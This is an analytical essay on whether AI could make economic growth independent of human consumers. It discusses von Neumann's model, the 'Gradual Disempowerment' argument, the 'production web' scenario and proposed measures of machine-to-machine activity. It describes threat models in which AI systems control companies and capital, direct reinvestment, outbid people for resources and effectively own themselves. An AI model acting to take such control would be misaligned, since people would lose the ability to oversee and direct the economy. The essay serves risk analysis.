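Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that von Neumann's model doesn't separate producers from consumers. A worker's food is an input, like the fuel for a machine. If machines replaced all the workers, their food would no longer be an input and the economy could keep growing. According to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, Michio Morishima extended the model in 1960 so that workers choose what to buy with their wages, and owners spend part of their profits on goods for themselves.

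The model proves that growth without consumers is mathematically possible, but not that it is likely. Real chip factories need land, water and electricity, and they can't double these indefinitely. The assumption that owners reinvest everything matters even more, because most owners of profitable companies want to spend some of the money.

They might still reinvest nearly all of it if they were afraid of falling behind. Two countries that each want the larger stock of chips for military reasons could put all their spare output into making more chips, for as long as their people tolerated it. This would again be a contest, driven by a human wish for security. Investors can also build far too much because they expect customers who never come. This looks like production for its own sake, but it ends when investors stop expecting those customers.

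Growth could become fully independent of people only if someone or something other than a human consumer kept deciding to reinvest. AI systems that controlled companies and their money could do this.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy could move in this direction without any AI system planning it. The paper starts from two ways people influence large institutions. They do so deliberately when they vote, boycott companies, go on strike and choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because institutions need their work, money and cooperation and so have to keep them reasonably well off.

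Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, and about 60 percent of output goes to pay for labour. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, customers can rely on finding coffee because many farmers, drivers and baristas get paid to supply it, and can afford it mainly because other people pay them for their own work. If AI did most of the work, much less money would reach workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want.

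Suppose an economy produces $100 of output. Workers get $60 and spend it all, while owners get $40 and spend a quarter of it on themselves, so household spending is $70. If AI reduces the workers' share to $20, owners get $80 and spend $20 of it on themselves, so household spending falls to $40. The other $60 goes into things like new data centres.

But total output may also grow. If it triples to $300 and the shares stay as they were after the change, households spend $120, more than before. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome *relative disempowerment*, in which people are richer but direct a smaller part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

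The argument also holds that a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to a competitor that lets AI decide faster. Employing people also involves taxes and safety rules that don't apply to AI. People have less reason to train for a job that AI may soon do, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and even more reason to use AI. Each company may be acting sensibly, as in the contests described earlier.

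Governments could change in a similar way. They currently depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one that relies on oil revenue and can ignore its citizens.

"Gradual Disempowerment" is a theoretical argument that draws on history and economics, and it does not measure disempowerment by AI. Its weakest step is probably the inference that if AI does the work, it will come to direct the economy, because machines have done more and more of the work for two centuries and people still own them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left the thinking to people, whereas AI could replace people at nearly all mental work.

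### Would ownership, law or consumer choice prevent it?

If people own the AI companies, they receive the profits and can spend them as they like. A retired teacher whose pension fund holds shares in a chip maker does no work for that company but still receives some of its income. This may be the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues, because it doesn't require people to be useful as workers.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that owners might do well for a long time, but doubt that ownership would preserve their influence. They cite an essay by Millidge (2025), who points out that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting out rich. The example is only partly convincing because the aristocrats lost influence to other people. It shows that today's owners could lose out, but not that humans as a whole would.

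A harder problem is that owners may leave the decisions to AI. A shareholder who can't follow what a company does has a legal claim to its profits but little say in how it makes them. Kulveit and colleagues also raise the possibility that some AI systems could effectively own themselves, although a law against ownership by AI could make that much harder. Most people also own little. If a few hundred people owned nearly all the AI companies, demand would still follow what humans want, but mostly what those few hundred people want.

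Governments could tax AI profits and share out the money, require human approval of important decisions, or limit what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measures like these but expect them to be mostly temporary. Companies would have strong reasons to get around the rules, and a country with strict rules might fall behind one without them.

They also think redistribution could make governments less accountable. A government that collects its taxes from AI companies no longer depends much on its citizens, while those living on state payments depend on it. This danger is real but not inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may survive a change in the source of government revenue, especially if people set up the new arrangements while they still have plenty of bargaining power.

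If consumers refuse to buy a product, the company that makes it should fail, and so should its suppliers, however automated they are. Kulveit and colleagues argue that consumers' power to refuse depends on having money to spend, and that their share of it would shrink. AI systems may also choose products on people's behalf.

Boycotts work badly against companies that sell only to other companies. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Critch and Russell (2023), in which automated companies trade more and more with one another because they can make deals faster that way. Eventually they form a closed "production web" that needs no human workers or customers. This is close to von Neumann's economy, except that it starts inside a normal one. The companies would have to supply one another with everything they need, from electricity to repairs, before they could do without human customers.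 Until then, consumers could still affect them through the companies that sell to people.

The replies are strongest in combination. Shareholders have more control when the law requires companies to explain their decisions, and consumers have more when redistribution gives them money. Kulveit and colleagues argue, conversely, that losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in another, since rich companies can lobby governments and shape public opinion. Both can be right, so it may matter a great deal whether people act before or after they have lost much of their economic influence.

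### How much do machines do for other machines?

Kulveit and colleagues call for better measurements, including AI's share of economic output and how much AI systems spend without supervision. The available figures mostly measure AI use. Demirer and colleagues report, for instance, that Claude Code alone had signed or written more than 5 percent of public commits on GitHub by early 2026. That figure certainly undercounts AI-written code, and it doesn't show whether a person or another machine asked for the work.

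Code review gives a more direct measure of AI systems working for other AI systems, but the results vary widely between settings. At the company studied by He and colleagues, at least 74 percent of pull requests had both an AI author and an AI reviewer by April 2026, if the company's figures for AI authorship and AI review describe the same month. In the public projects studied by Zhong and colleagues, fewer than 1 percent of the conversations started by AI reviewers were about changes known to come from agents.

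Several other possible measures have the same basic problem:

- *Tokens* are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI suppliers usually charge by the token. A supplier could count the tokens that pass between agents. But if someone asks for a holiday plan and one agent consults ten others, nearly all the tokens pass between machines, even though a person wanted the plan and will use it.
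- Automated web traffic includes programs that index pages for search engines or compare prices, many of which are older than today's AI. Companies that sell protection against bots publish estimates of this traffic, and they benefit when it looks large.
- Payments by AI agents might seem to show machines buying for themselves. However, an agent that buys a train ticket is usually buying it for a passenger. Payment companies also have an interest in making this market look important.

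Machine-to-machine activity can therefore be high while the loop gain is low. A company could measure the gain among its own agents by labeling every job with the name of the job before it. Measuring it across companies is much harder. For example, when an applicant's AI-written letter leads an employer to buy AI screening, neither the applicant nor the employer has a record of the whole chain.

National statistics could help a little. They already record what industries buy from one another, so statisticians could work out how much of the AI industry's output goes to other AI companies and how much to households, hospitals or banks. But statisticians would count the employer's screening tool as an ordinary business purchase, even if the employer bought it only to deal with a flood of AI-written applications.

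Household consumption as a share of total output is a cruder measure, but it is already available. The share would be close to zero in an economy like von Neumann's, but Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 70 percent in the United States. A fall over many years would be a warning sign, particularly if spending on chips and data centres took its place, though a fall over two or three years could just be an investment boom. Nobody has measured loop gain for the whole economy, so we don't know whether it is 0.05 or 0.5, or whether it is rising.
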